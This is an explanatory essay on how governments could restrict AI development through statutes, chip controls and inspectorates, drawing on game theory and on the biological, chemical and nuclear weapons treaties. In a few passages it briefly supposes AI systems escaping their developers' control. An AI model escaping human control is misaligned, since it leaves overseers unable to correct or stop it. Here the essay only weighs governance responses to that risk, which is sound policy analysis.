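# Combining legal, technical and institutional tools to restrict AI

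## What restricting AI means, and why promises to do so need backing

Restricting artificial intelligence (AI) means limiting how people build powerful AI systems, how they use them, or how far the systems and the means of making them spread. Governments do this through statutes, export licences and court orders. Companies do it by withholding a system, or by promising to. Internationally, promises have come first. Baker (2024), in *International law and advanced AI*, counted two safety summits, a G7 process and a United Nations advisory body within twenty months of ChatGPT's launch, and described most of the diplomacy as non-binding "soft law". A rival can rely on such a promise only if it is a credible commitment, meaning that others would notice a breach and that breaking the promise would not benefit whoever made it.

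A modern AI model begins as a program with billions of adjustable numbers. During training, the developer runs enormous amounts of data through the program and adjusts the numbers until its output improves. The finished numbers are the model's weights, and anyone who has them can run the model and alter it. Running the trained model, for example to answer a question or write code, is called inference. Training and inference both use computing power, or compute, which comes mostly from specialised chips. Engineers measure the size of a training run in FLOP, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation.

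Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, estimates that a frontier model, one of the most capable at a given time, may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train, while a cluster of only a few chips can run it. The weights of the top freely downloadable models take up about one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. An inspector could therefore find the building full of equipment needed to train a model more easily than a copy of the finished model.

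A government can restrict the development, deployment or diffusion of AI. Development covers training a model, improving it later and testing it inside the company. Barnett describes a regime in which states would prohibit any training run above a compute threshold, a set amount of training compute. Deployment means putting a model to use, whether among the developer's own staff or for customers. The European Union's AI Act restricts deployment by banning certain uses outright, such as social scoring, regardless of the model involved. Diffusion is the spread of models, chips and know-how to more actors. An open-weight model has diffused almost as widely as possible, because anyone can download its weights. American export controls on advanced chips are an attempt to slow diffusion to China.

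A ban on particular uses is simple to write, but Baker points out that it does little about a system that malfunctions, or escapes its developers' control, in a use the law permits. Rules on development address that danger earlier, but they depend on a threshold that somebody has to keep updating. Chips are the most practical input to control, because officials can count, track and withhold them, and because few companies make them. Barnett gives another reason to act before training rather than after it. Once a dangerous model exists, containing it means watching every small cluster that could run it, and a state that deletes its copy may be unable to prove to others that no other copy remains.

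### Rules, devices and bodies

A legal tool is a rule that forbids or requires something and sets out what follows from a breach. For example, a ban on training above a threshold is written into a statute or treaty, which fixes the amount of compute, names those who must obey and attaches a consequence. Without the rule, nobody can say whether a large training run was a violation.

To find a hidden data centre, a government needs a technical tool as well as a written promise. A technical tool is a device, program or measurement that blocks an activity or shows whether it is happening. For example, a chip that cannot join a cluster above the permitted size prevents a breach, whereas a log of the chip's activity only provides evidence, which has no effect until someone reads it.

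Reading it and acting on it is the job of an institutional tool, which is a body with the staff, authority and procedures to inspect, decide, enforce and lift restrictions. Examples include an inspectorate and a licensing office. The need to lift restrictions is easy to forget.

*Against racing to AGI* (2025) distinguishes verification from enforcement, which people often confuse when they discuss such bodies. Verification means gathering evidence that lets one party judge whether another is keeping an agreement. Enforcement changes what a party can expect to gain by cheating. An agreement with excellent verification but no enforcement would expose violations but not stop them.

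### Why two sides can want restraint and still race

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) assigns illustrative payoffs to two governments, each home to a leading AI programme and convinced that a race is dangerous. If both pause, each gets 2.5. If both race, each gets 1.0, because racing costs money and raises the chance of catastrophe. If one advances in secret while the other keeps its promise to pause, the one that cheats gets 3.2 and the other gets 0.6.

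Each government does better by advancing, whatever its rival does. Advancing yields 3.2 instead of 2.5 if the rival pauses, and 1.0 instead of 0.6 if the rival advances. So both advance and end up with 1.0, although each would have received 2.5 if both had paused. Neither government has misread the other, and exchanging sincere statements about the dangers of racing would not change the payoffs.

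Political scientists call this a commitment problem, and the standard account of it comes from the study of war. War is wasteful, so two states that agree on how a war would probably go should both prefer a settlement reflecting that outcome to fighting. In *Rationalist explanations for war*, Fearon (1995) asked why they sometimes fail to reach one. They fail partly because states conceal their strength and bluff about their resolve. But even states that conceal nothing can fail to reach a settlement, because neither can trust the other to keep it.

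Fearon describes two gunslingers who would each most like to shoot the other in the back, but who both prefer a quiet life to a gunfight. With no sheriff in town, neither can credibly promise to leave the other alone. Expecting to meet again does not solve the problem. People usually keep bargains because a cheat suffers for it in later dealings, but here the victim would be dead and unable to retaliate.

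According to Fearon, no settlement can hold by itself once the advantage of striking first exceeds the two sides' combined losses from fighting. That advantage is the difference between a state's chance of winning if it strikes first and its chance if the enemy does. Suppose, with invented figures, that striking first raises either side's chance of victory from 30 to 70 per cent, and that each side's losses from a war would equal 15 per cent of the value of whatever they are disputing. Each can then expect 55 per cent from a surprise attack (70 minus 15) and will not accept less. Their demands add up to 110 per cent, so no division can satisfy both.

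Thomas Schelling, an economist who shaped Cold War thinking about arms control, had earlier described a milder problem, which he called the "reciprocal fear of surprise attack". Neither side wants to strike, but each would if it expected the other to. Fearon doubts that two states would stay stuck in this position, since they could talk. Which of these problems AI poses matters a great deal. If governments race only because each expects the other to, some openness and a direct line of communication might be enough. If each would take a secret lead given the chance, talking would not remove the temptation.

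A state that is growing stronger cannot make a binding promise not to use its advantage later, so a declining rival may prefer to fight now. Powell (2006) argued that the same basic mechanism underlies this case and the first-strike case. The forum post *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies Fearon's reasoning to the period before one state builds superintelligence, an AI far beyond human ability, and finds a significant risk of pre-emptive war.

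The historical record gives reasons for caution about the stark version of this argument. European leaders in July 1914 apparently held extreme views about the value of striking first, but Fearon does not find that they thought this made war unavoidable. The temptation to strike first left less room for a bargain, and other causes also contributed to the war. A rising state can also have good reason to limit the sources of its new strength, for example through a verified cap on compute, because this may avert an attack.

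### What it takes to deter a cheat

Backing a promise means turning the breach into a bad bet. As an illustration, say that a penalty deters cheating when

p × q × F > g

where p is the chance that others detect the breach, q the chance that someone then applies the penalty, F the size of the penalty and g the gain from cheating. The figures that follow are invented. Let the gain be 100 and the penalty 400, so that anyone who pays it regrets having cheated.

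If monitoring is weak but the enforcer is reliable, with p at 0.1 and q at 0.8, the expected penalty is 0.1 × 0.8 × 400, or 32, which is far less than the gain from cheating. If better monitoring raises p to 0.6, the expected penalty rises to 192, which is more than the gain. But if the enforcer then becomes reluctant to act and q falls to 0.1, the expected penalty drops to 24, which is lower than it was under weak monitoring with a reliable enforcer.

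Roughly, technical tools raise p, institutional tools raise q, and legal tools set F and define what counts as a breach. The terms multiply, so a value near zero for any of them makes the product small. A larger penalty can compensate for a low p or q, but the penalty needed grows quickly. It would have to exceed 1,250 with p at 0.1 and q at 0.8, and about 1,667 with p at 0.6 and q at 0.1. Penalties that large usually hurt whoever imposes them too, which makes them less likely to be imposed, so q falls as F rises.

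The inequality also assumes that the penalty will eventually be imposed, like a fine. That assumption fails when the breach brings decisive power. A state that has secretly built an AI strong enough to overpower its rivals need not accept the penalty, so F drops towards zero exactly when g is largest. Detection then helps only if it comes while the other states can still respond.

Gan builds this deadline into the game between the two governments. If the honest side discovers the cheating in time, it restarts its own programme and both sides return to the race, which is worth 1.0 to each. The threat to restart is believable because the honest side would get only 0.6 by waiting. If the discovery comes too late, the cheat gets 3.2. Keeping the promise is worth 2.5, so cheating stops being the better bet once the chance of timely discovery reaches about 32 per cent. At that level, a secret programme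 that went ahead anyway would still succeed about 68 per cent of the time, so a government that regards a single success as a catastrophe will want much more monitoring than deterrence alone requires.

The time available to discover a breach also shrinks as a pause goes on. Chips keep accumulating, so a cheat who starts later moves faster. In Gan's example, the weaker side is six months behind and would need 12 months to catch a leader that had stopped. A year into the pause it would need 8.6 months, and after two years 5.7. An inspectorate that takes ten months to discover a breach would therefore be fast enough at the start of the pause but too slow a year later.

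From month 18.9 of the pause, the monitoring needed to deter a breach would cost each side more than the pause is worth to it. If a response starts two months after a breach is discovered, that point comes at month 10.9 instead. If monitoring costs half as much, the agreement can last through month 31.8. Gan stresses that these dates follow from assumed inputs, so they don't predict how long a real treaty would last. The finding that a pause becomes harder to sustain over time depends on a much weaker assumption, that compute keeps growing while capability stands still.

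*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), which concerns rule-keeping devices built into AI chips, suggests a related way to compare agreements, by how little each one increases the first defector's chance of winning the race. An agreement that relies on mutual checking has an advantage by this measure because each side can drop its restraint as soon as it detects the other breaking out. This advantage is easy to miss because the agreement looks unstable when either side can break out suddenly.

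States that keep their word need confidence that the enforcer will treat them differently from those that cheat. In the earlier illustrative example, with p at 0.6 and q at 0.8, a cheat faced an expected penalty of 192. Suppose an honest state also runs a 30 per cent risk of suffering the penalty, through a false alarm or a hostile majority on the governing body. Its expected loss is 120. Cheating then adds only 72 to what the state would suffer anyway, which is less than the gain of 100, so the penalty no longer deters cheating even though nobody has weakened it or the monitoring.

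Similar doubts arise if the restrictions bind some parties more tightly than others, if they have no clear end, or if inspections expose military secrets. They also arise over what a powerful state might demand of a weaker one. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026), which examines how a country with powerful AI could credibly commit to restraint, lists as an open question how to limit such commitments to reasonable demands, such as respect for sovereignty. It treats verification as a problem of institutional design as well as engineering.

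### Building the means to stop before deciding to stop

Inspectorates and treaties take a long time to set up, and a government that became alarmed about AI in the near future would not have ten years to do it. Baker notes that more than ten years passed between the first UN discussions on supervising nuclear material and an agreed statute for the International Atomic Energy Agency.

Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, conclude that the world should first build the capacity to halt AI development and debate using it later. Both work on technical governance at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Berkeley nonprofit that regards human extinction as a likely result of the present course. Their term for this capacity is an "Off Switch", the "technical, legal, and institutional infrastructure" needed to shut down dangerous AI projects anywhere in the world.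 Using it fully would mean a "Halt", a global moratorium on frontier development and deployment, perhaps for decades, until researchers can justify confidence that continuing is safe. Barnett and Scher want a Halt but accept that most of the world does not, so they ask for the capacity to impose one.

The argument is meant to persuade even people who think that AI will stay under control, since they may still want governments to be able to find and close a project that is helping terrorists make a biological weapon. The switch could have levels that differ in how long a stoppage lasts and how many activities it forbids. A full Halt would probably happen in stages. Governments might first have to deal with an emergency, then hold a pause for months or years while they build a sturdier arrangement, and then maintain a long moratorium. The United States might manage the pause alone for a while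 if its lead were large enough. Otherwise China would have to take part from the start.

In the later paper, Barnett explains why waiting to restrict AI is risky. Researchers keep reducing the compute needed to reach a given level of ability, and estimates of the reduction range from threefold to sixtyfold a year. At the low end, a model that takes 9,000 chips to train today would take 1,000 in two years, given the same training time. At the high end, it would take two or three. A compute threshold low enough to cover dangerous training now could miss it entirely by then. Barnett considers this kind of progress and the release of a dangerous model almost impossible to reverse, whereas governments could still repair a failure of chip monitoring. It may be impossible to tell when the last chance to restrict AI has passed.

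Barnett and Scher compare the Halt with three other futures. In a US National Project, the American government races to build superintelligence and uses it to control AI development everywhere. Light-Touch resembles the present, with private companies in charge and little intervention. Under Threat of Sabotage, great powers hold one another back by threatening to wreck dangerous projects. They rate each future for four dangers, including "lock-in", a harmful order the world cannot escape, such as a permanent global dictatorship.

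| Scenario | Loss of control over AI | Misuse | War | Lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off Switch and Halt | Low | Low | Low | Mid |
| US National Project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light-Touch | High | High | Mid | Mid |
| Threat of Sabotage | Mid | Low | High | Mid |

The ratings are the judgement of Barnett and Scher, who favour the first row and seem to assume that a Halt would work. "Difficult to implement" appears among its drawbacks, but a Halt that half the world evaded would hardly deserve three Lows, since the most reckless programmes would be the ones still running. Barnett and Scher acknowledge that their preference makes sense only if states can reach a lasting consensus and enforce it, if it is hard to make advanced AI pursue the goals its developers intend, and if defensive technology often fails against AI-assisted attacks, especially biological ones.

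They also acknowledge that no detailed design exists. Their agenda contains about 400 research questions, including whether an American president currently has the legal power to halt AI development.

### The case for resilience

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, think that all this effort is going to the wrong place. They call AI transformative, expect it to keep improving quickly and take seriously the prospect of AI doing AI research. Their disagreement is about what determines AI's effects. In their view, a new capability has to pass through companies, regulators, professions and habits before it changes much, and these change at their own speed.

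Kapoor and colleagues use medicine as an example. Enthusiasts say that superintelligence will soon cure nearly all diseases, and sceptics reply only that clinical trials are the slow part. Kapoor and colleagues want to ask what prevents faster testing and how the regulator should change. They make a similar complaint about people who want to slow AI down. In their view, some of the industry's strongest critics share many AI chief executives' belief that raw capability will settle everything, so these critics concentrate on capability and neglect the institutions that have to cope with it. Slowing down can provide valuable time, but somebody has to use it to prepare those institutions. Kapoor and colleagues are equally critical of people who want to keep existing professions and procedures unchanged.

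Their alternative is resilience, which RAND (2026) defines as the ability to withstand shocks, adapt and recover. RAND wants to make it the central goal of AI policy. Narayanan and Kapoor had earlier proposed resilience as a main defence in *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay that counts electricity and the internet as "normal" technologies. They made a fuller case against restriction in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, a reply to the journalist Derek Thompson. The Knight First Amendment Institute published both essays.

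Much of that case rests on experience with computer security. When worms began to spread through the internet and cause billions of dollars in damage, software makers improved browsers and operating systems, issued patches faster and paid outsiders to report flaws. Governments did not restrict access to computers. Tools that find vulnerabilities at a scale no human could match have been free to download for years, and they have helped defenders more than attackers, partly because defenders have deeper access to the systems they test. Kapoor and Narayanan want hospitals, schools, power grids and small public agencies protected in the same way. For biology, they propose screening orders for synthetic genetic material and tracking dangerous substances. Such measures work whether or not an attacker uses AI.

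By contrast, they consider restriction brittle because it depends on a single chokepoint. Nuclear controls could work, at enormous cost, because a bomb needs enriched uranium. But the techniques for building AI are widely known, and open-weight models follow the best closed ones within months. One discovery that made training cheap could make the restrictions fail, and a society that had relied on them without preparing anything else would suffer more damage.

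On chips, Kapoor and Narayanan's argument and the argument for an Off Switch seem to be describing different things. Barnett and Baker are right that training a new frontier model takes large numbers of chips from a concentrated industry, which gives governments something physical to control. Kapoor and Narayanan are also right that nothing comparable restricts a capability once many people have it. A limit on the next training run is therefore easier to defend than a limit on the spread of existing capabilities, although falling compute requirements weaken both limits.

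The two sides also focus on different dangers. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay is about misuse, where patches and screening clearly help. Barnett and Scher worry most about AI systems that escape human control, and patching a hospital network would do little to prevent that. They doubt that defence will keep up even with misuse. A government can do both. Kapoor and Narayanan themselves allow that testing before release, done well, could give defenders time to prepare, and they regard export controls on chips as a modest measure over which reasonable people can differ. They also admit that resilience is harder to put into practice, because it requires legislation, money and cooperation among many agencies, which the American government has been bad at supplying, while a restriction needs only an order from the executive.

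### Who holds the switch

People worry about restriction partly because of that convenience. Kapoor and Narayanan call a government intervention extraordinary to the extent that it acts on harms that have not yet happened, burdens people who did not cause them, and bypasses the ordinary democratic process. They expect restrictions on AI to become more extraordinary over time. If controls on companies don't fully work, the government will want control over open-weight models, then over access to models through the internet, and then perhaps over what researchers publish and where they may travel. They see an early sign of this in the US government's designation of Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, as a supply chain risk. AI will not be the last technology with dangerous uses, so governments would also use powers taken to restrict AI for other purposes.

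In their historical examples, some government measures were reversed and others lasted. In the 1990s the US government restricted the export of encryption software, proposed guaranteed government access to private communications, and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released an encryption program. Court rulings and executive action eventually undid the restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking and commerce. But the surveillance powers that grew up after the terrorist bombings of the dynamite era remained in place.

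Barnett and Scher accept that governments could abuse an Off Switch. But they see no safe path to superintelligence without some coordinated control over AI development, and they think a treaty that many states enforce together, with the same obligations for all, is less likely to end in tyranny than one country winning a race. This is a fair point against the US National Project. It is weaker against Light-Touch, because they give it the same middling rating for lock-in as their own proposal, and they rate no scenario in their table Low.

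Equal obligations would not settle the matter either, because somebody has to decide when the Halt ends. Barnett and Scher would end it once there is justified confidence that progress can resume without catastrophic risk, which they say could take decades of research whose content nobody can yet specify. Until then, the body that judged the evidence would decide which companies and countries could build the most valuable technology in the world. Barnett and Scher suggest that the American government, the UN Security Council or a coalition of states might control the switch, but they list preventing any of them from seizing it for other ends as an unsolved problem.

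## Treaties on biological, chemical and nuclear weapons

Governments have given international bodies powers of this kind before, to control weapons of mass destruction, but the three main treaties differ greatly in how much power they grant. The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) of 1972 contains little beyond a ban. The Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC), in force since 1997, adds inspectors, a governing council and rules for the chemical industry. The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, forbids nuclear weapons to all but five of its members and relies on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) to check that the others comply. States have broken all three treaties, and each case shows which tool was missing or weak.

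### Biological weapons: a ban without inspectors

In November 1969 President Nixon ended American work on offensive biological weapons and promised to destroy the stockpile. *Legacy and impact of the 1925 Geneva Protocol* recounts that he was under pressure over the use of tear gas and defoliants in Vietnam. The BWC opened for signature in April 1972 and took effect in March 1975. Under Article I, as summarised in UNODA's *Biological Weapons Convention*, members promise never to develop, produce, stockpile or acquire biological weapons. They may keep germs and toxins only in quantities suited to vaccines and other peaceful purposes. The treaty created no inspectorate. A member that suspected another of cheating could complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

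The Soviet government decided to build a large biological weapons programme at about the time Nixon closed the American one. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016) describes it as driven by new biotechnology, above all recombinant DNA, which joins genes from different organisms. The programme ran for nearly two decades in breach of the treaty. According to *Bioweapons from Russia* in Issues in Science and Technology, it had five military facilities and nearly 50 other institutes and plants, which worked under the cover of the Academy of Sciences, the agriculture and health ministries and a supposedly civilian drug enterprise called Biopreparat. The Congressional Research Service's *Preventing Proliferation of Biological Weapons* (2002) reports that its capabilities far exceeded those of any other known biological weapons programme.

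In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and no international body had the right to inspect the site. Davis (1999) writes in *Nuclear blindness* that Western governments closed intelligence desks and cut budgets after the 1972 ban on biological weapons, and that even after Sverdlovsk a senior British official called the biological threat nebulous. The full scale of the Soviet programme emerged only when senior scientists defected in 1989 and 1992. The ban may therefore have made detection less likely, because governments that trusted it stopped looking for violations.

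The lack of inspection also hurt the United States, which was keeping its word. In the late 1960s the American government ran a deception campaign that falsely implied it had a secret biological programme. The historians Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas call this "a horrendous mistake" because it may have strengthened a Soviet belief that the Americans had never stopped their weapons work, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*. Without inspectors, the United States had no good way to prove that it had stopped.

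From 1995, members of the Biological Weapons Convention negotiated a protocol that would have added declarations of relevant laboratories, routine visits to them and investigations of suspected breaches. The United States rejected the draft in July 2001. American officials argued that the visits would not detect cheating, because the same tanks can be used to produce vaccines or weapons, and that inspectors would learn about secret defence work and drug companies' methods. The negotiators worked by consensus, so the American refusal ended the talks. Members also disagreed on other issues, including demands from several developing countries for looser export controls on biological equipment.

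The American objection was strong for small programmes, because a laboratory can destroy a culture before a visit and regrow it from a vial afterwards. It was weaker for a programme like the Soviet one, which needed dozens of institutes and industrial production lines. Its managers would have had to invent a consistent false account of all of them, and even imperfect inspection would have made that harder, but the treaty currently has only a small support office.

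### Chemical weapons: declarations, schedules and inspectors

Under the CWC, any toxic chemical, listed or not, counts as a weapon unless its owner intends it for a permitted purpose and holds it in a type and quantity that fit that purpose. Trapp (2019), in *Compliance Management under the Chemical Weapons Convention*, explains that this "general purpose criterion" also covers chemicals that nobody has yet discovered. Trapp is a chemist who advised the treaty's negotiators and then worked for 13 years at the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which enforces the treaty. Such a rule has become more valuable because AI can help find new toxic chemicals quickly. Emery‑Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024), in *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence*, describe how researchers at a small American drug company used AI to search for toxic molecules and had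 40,000 candidates within hours. Some were known nerve agents, and the software predicted that many others would be far more poisonous.

Inspectors cannot check intentions at every chemical plant, so they use lists of chemicals, called schedules, to decide where to go. Schedule 1 contains nerve agents such as sarin and other chemicals with almost no peaceful use. Schedule 2 covers dangerous chemicals that industry uses in modest amounts, and Schedule 3 covers those it makes in bulk. Each member declares its weapons, former weapons plants and relevant factories. Inspectors confirm the declaration and, on later visits, check whether the activity at a site still matches it. They report the facts, and an Executive Council of 41 states decides how to respond. The full membership can suspend a violator's rights or refer a grave case to the UN Security Council.

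The Chemical Weapons Convention is the only treaty that has eliminated a whole class of declared weapons under international supervision. Eight states declared 72,304 tonnes of chemical weapons, and inspectors have verified the destruction of all of it, according to the OPCW (2025). The United States was the last to finish, in July 2023. Of 97 declared production plants, members destroyed 74 and converted 23 to peaceful use. In 2024 the OPCW carried out 229 inspections, 200 of them at industrial sites.

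Members were slower to submit declarations and pass the national measures the treaty requires. At the end of 1999 almost a third of the initial declarations were still missing, and a 2013 review found that 97 members had yet to pass all the required measures. As Trapp explains, the OPCW generally treated these failures as a lack of capacity and sent help. National law matters because a treaty binds states, while companies answer to the law of the country they work in. India dealt with this by copying the treaty's ban into its own statute, in a schedule published by its national authority, NACWC, under the heading *Provisions of the Convention Which Shall Have the Force of Law*.

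The Chemical Weapons Convention's most powerful instrument is the challenge inspection. Any member can demand that inspectors go to any site in another member's territory, declared or not, and only a three-quarters vote of the Executive Council can stop them. By the end of 2024 no member had requested one, although the United States had accused Iran of violations for years. A government that requests an inspection may have to reveal how it knows where to look. If inspectors then find nothing, the accused government can present the result as proof of innocence.

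In April 2018 the United States led missile strikes on sites linked to Syria's chemical weapons programme. Paul Walker, a disarmament specialist at Green Cross International, asked why a government with such precise intelligence had not requested a challenge inspection. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2020) takes up that question. The threat of a challenge inspection may have deterred some cheating, but no state has requested one in more than 25 years, so a state that cheats has little reason to expect one.

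### Syria

Syria joined the CWC in 2013, after sarin rockets killed more than a thousand people in the Ghouta suburbs of Damascus. It declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, which other countries helped remove and destroy. Inspectors soon concluded that the declaration was incomplete. The OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026) reports that the organisation has raised 26 issues since 2014 and resolved seven of them. It also lists more than 100 suspected locations beyond the 26 that Syria had declared.

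The OPCW also established that the Syrian armed forces had carried out several chemical attacks. In July 2020 the OPCW's Council gave Syria 90 days to declare what it still held, but Syria did none of what the Council asked. Nine months after the ultimatum, the members suspended Syria's voting rights, the first such penalty in the organisation's history according to the Associated Press' *Chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria's voting rights* (2026). The Security Council could have done more, but Russia and China had vetoed sanctions on Syria in 2017.

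The inspectors were right to doubt Syria's declaration. After President Bashar Assad fell in December 2024, they gained access to sites, documents and former weapons scientists, and found that his government had continually tried to mislead them, according to the OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Thirtieth Session of the Conference* (2025). In May 2026 they found dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets. Syria's new government then added a production plant and two storage sites to the country's declaration, according to Arab News' *Syria says it has handed over 100,000 documents to chemical weapons watchdog*. In August inspectors verified the destruction of 42 of the bombs.

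The technical work was good enough to show that the declaration was false, but not to find what was missing while the government was hiding it. Enforcement was the larger failure, because losing its vote in The Hague matters little to a government that is using nerve gas to survive a civil war.

Syria also shows how a body lifts a penalty. Under the 2021 decision, Syria would regain its rights once it had completed every required measure. In November 2025 the members let the Council take partial progress into account instead, and in July 2026 it restored the rights by consensus, as DW reported. Ten days earlier, 19 of the 26 issues were still open, according to the Syrian Network for Human Rights (SNHR). Rewarding cooperation seems sensible when a new government has inherited the problem. But a state that may face a penalty now knows that the terms can be loosened or tightened later.

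### Nuclear weapons: counting material

Under the NPT, every member except the five that tested a bomb before 1967 promises not to acquire one and accepts IAEA inspection. In return, members without the bomb get access to civilian nuclear technology, and the five promise to negotiate on disarmament. The inspections, called safeguards, consist largely of bookkeeping for uranium and plutonium.

The operator of a plant first divides it into zones, measures whatever enters or leaves each one and keeps a running account, which the state reports to the IAEA. At intervals, usually once a year, the operator stops work and measures everything present. Inspectors repeat some of the measurements with their own instruments. They also check the seals and cameras they left behind, which show whether anyone has moved material between visits. Then they work out how much is missing:

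material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

Suppose a plant begins the year with 100 kilograms of plutonium, receives 800, ships 790 and ends with 106. The account is 4 kilograms short. The IAEA uses 8 kilograms as the amount from which a state could make a first bomb, so the gap deserves attention, but it doesn't prove theft. Every measurement is slightly wrong, and if the errors typically add up to 3 kilograms, a gap of 4 is unremarkable. At a plant ten times as large, with the same relative precision, the typical error would be 30 kilograms, almost enough for four bombs. Large plants therefore need cameras, seals and continuous monitoring as well as accounts.

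The IAEA bases its detection deadlines on how long a state would need to turn diverted material into a weapon. It aims to detect a diversion of separated plutonium or highly enriched uranium within a month, because either could be made into a bomb within weeks.

This method does not suit chemicals. Trapp notes that the OPCW keeps systematic accounts only for declared weapons and specialised production equipment, and relies mostly on risk assessment and spot checks because toxic chemicals and their ingredients are too varied and too common to count.

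### What the accounts missed

Nuclear material accounting covers only what a state declares. Iraq had belonged to the NPT since 1969, and throughout the 1980s inspectors visited its main research centre, Tuwaitha, and found its declared material in order. After Iraq's defeat in the 1991 Gulf War, the Security Council let inspectors go anywhere in the country, and they uncovered a large secret effort to enrich uranium. Part of it used electromagnets, a Manhattan Project method that Western experts had thought obsolete. Some of the work had taken place at Tuwaitha, in buildings the inspectors had not visited. After invading Kuwait in 1990, Iraq had also begun a crash programme to extract uranium from the reactor fuel that inspectors were counting, hoping to have a bomb before they noticed.

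The instruments had worked, but the mandate was too narrow. In practice, inspectors went only to agreed points in declared buildings. The IAEA could legally request a special inspection elsewhere, but it had never done so to look for a hidden site.

The Additional Protocol, which the IAEA approved in 1997, gave inspectors more information and access. A state that accepts it must also declare its uranium mines, its research on making nuclear fuel, its factories for centrifuge parts and its exports of specialised equipment. Inspectors can visit at 24 hours' notice, or two hours' if they are already on the site, and can wipe surfaces for microscopic particles that reveal past enrichment. They can therefore look for material the state never declared. More than 140 states have brought the protocol into force, but it is voluntary. Iran, which had been applying it provisionally, stopped in February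 2021.

The North Korean case shows that detecting a violation does not ensure effective enforcement. North Korea joined the NPT in 1985 and admitted inspectors in 1992, saying that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium, all on one occasion. Samples showed that it had separated plutonium several times. In 1993 the IAEA demanded access to two suspected waste sites. North Korea refused and gave notice that it would leave the treaty, then suspended the notice one day before it took effect. A 1994 deal with the United States froze its plutonium production but collapsed in 2002, when American officials accused it of enriching uranium in secret. North Korea expelled the inspectors, announced its withdrawal in January 2003 and tested a bomb in October 2006. The Security Council imposed economic sanctions only after the test, 14 years after inspectors had found the first discrepancy.

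The treaty made this easier. Article X lets a member leave with three months' notice if "extraordinary events" have endangered its supreme interests, and the treaty does not require a state that leaves to give up what it built as a member. A state can therefore come close to building a bomb with foreign help and under inspection, then leave the treaty.

### Supplier export lists

Countries that make specialised equipment can restrict its sale without the buyer's agreement. India tested a nuclear device in 1974 with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. The main exporters responded by forming what became the Nuclear Suppliers Group. Its members agree on lists of equipment to sell only under certain conditions, and each enforces the lists through its own export licences. After 1991, when inspectors found Western machine tools and electronics throughout Iraq's nuclear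 programme, the group added goods with both nuclear and ordinary uses. The Australia Group has coordinated similar lists for ingredients for chemical weapons since 1985, after Iraq used poison gas against Iran. It later added biological equipment.

Neither group is a treaty organisation or has inspectors, so the lists work only as well as each member's licensing office and customs service. The lists have slowed weapons programmes and made them more expensive, but they did not stop Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist whose network sold centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea through middlemen and workshops in countries with loose controls. Many developing countries also see the groups as a cartel that withholds technology that the treaties commit members to share.

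### Did states give up only what they did not want?

Sceptics argue that the successful treaties banned weapons governments could do without. Emery‑Xu and colleagues find no clear example of major powers restricting the development of a powerful military technology that lacked a ready substitute. The powers that gave up biological and chemical weapons had nuclear weapons, and the NPT let the five existing nuclear states keep theirs. Nixon abandoned biological weapons more than two years before the treaty banning them opened for signature. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all dropped radiological weapons, which would have spread radioactive dust, even though an attempt to ban them by treaty failed. On this view, the treaties mostly recorded decisions that governments had already made for their own reasons.

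The Soviet biological programme doesn't fit this account well, because the Soviet Union wanted plague and anthrax weapons even though it had a vast nuclear arsenal. The American programme also produced usable weapons, according to Davis, although Nixon's announcement gave the impression that it had failed to.

Smaller countries fit it even less well. Governments have considered or begun between 31 and 38 nuclear weapons programmes and abandoned most of them. South Korea and Taiwan each faced a dangerous neighbour and had obvious reasons to want a bomb, but both gave up their programmes under heavy American pressure, which inspections and export controls made easier to apply. In those cases outsiders seem to have changed what the government wanted by changing the consequences of building a bomb.

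Restraint was probably more common than it appears, because weapons that were built leave more evidence than weapons that were only proposed. Edward Teller, a designer of the hydrogen bomb, proposed a ten-gigaton device, about 670,000 times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb, and few people have heard of it. It is often unclear whether fear, cost, technical doubt or office politics ended such a project. Many of the abandoned technologies also required years of spending before they would have been useful. AI companies sell each new model while developing the next, so AI projects are less likely to be abandoned in the same way.

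The sceptical explanation fits great powers better than other states, which is discouraging for AI because restraint by the United States and China would matter most. But a cap on further training may be easier to accept than disarmament, because each side would keep the AI it already had. Existing AI is a closer substitute for a slightly better model than anything that could replace a state's only nuclear bomb.

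### How well the comparison fits AI

At least one draft AI agreement borrows from these treaties, but AI differs from the weapons in ways that affect each tool. Stolen plutonium leaves a shortfall in the inventory, but stolen model weights do not, because the thief takes a copy and leaves the original in place. Barnett worries about hidden copies, a problem that does not arise with sarin because inspectors can watch it being destroyed.

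Chips are more like uranium, and inspectors can count them without the measurement errors that affect plutonium accounting. But inspectors can tell from uranium's composition how far it has been enriched, whereas they cannot tell from a chip whether it has been used to train a forbidden model or forecast the weather. A register of chips would reveal missing ones, but to learn how the rest had been used, inspectors would need records of computation or access to the data centres. States have resisted intrusive access before, and a dispute over on-site inspections is one reason the 1963 nuclear test ban did not cover underground explosions.

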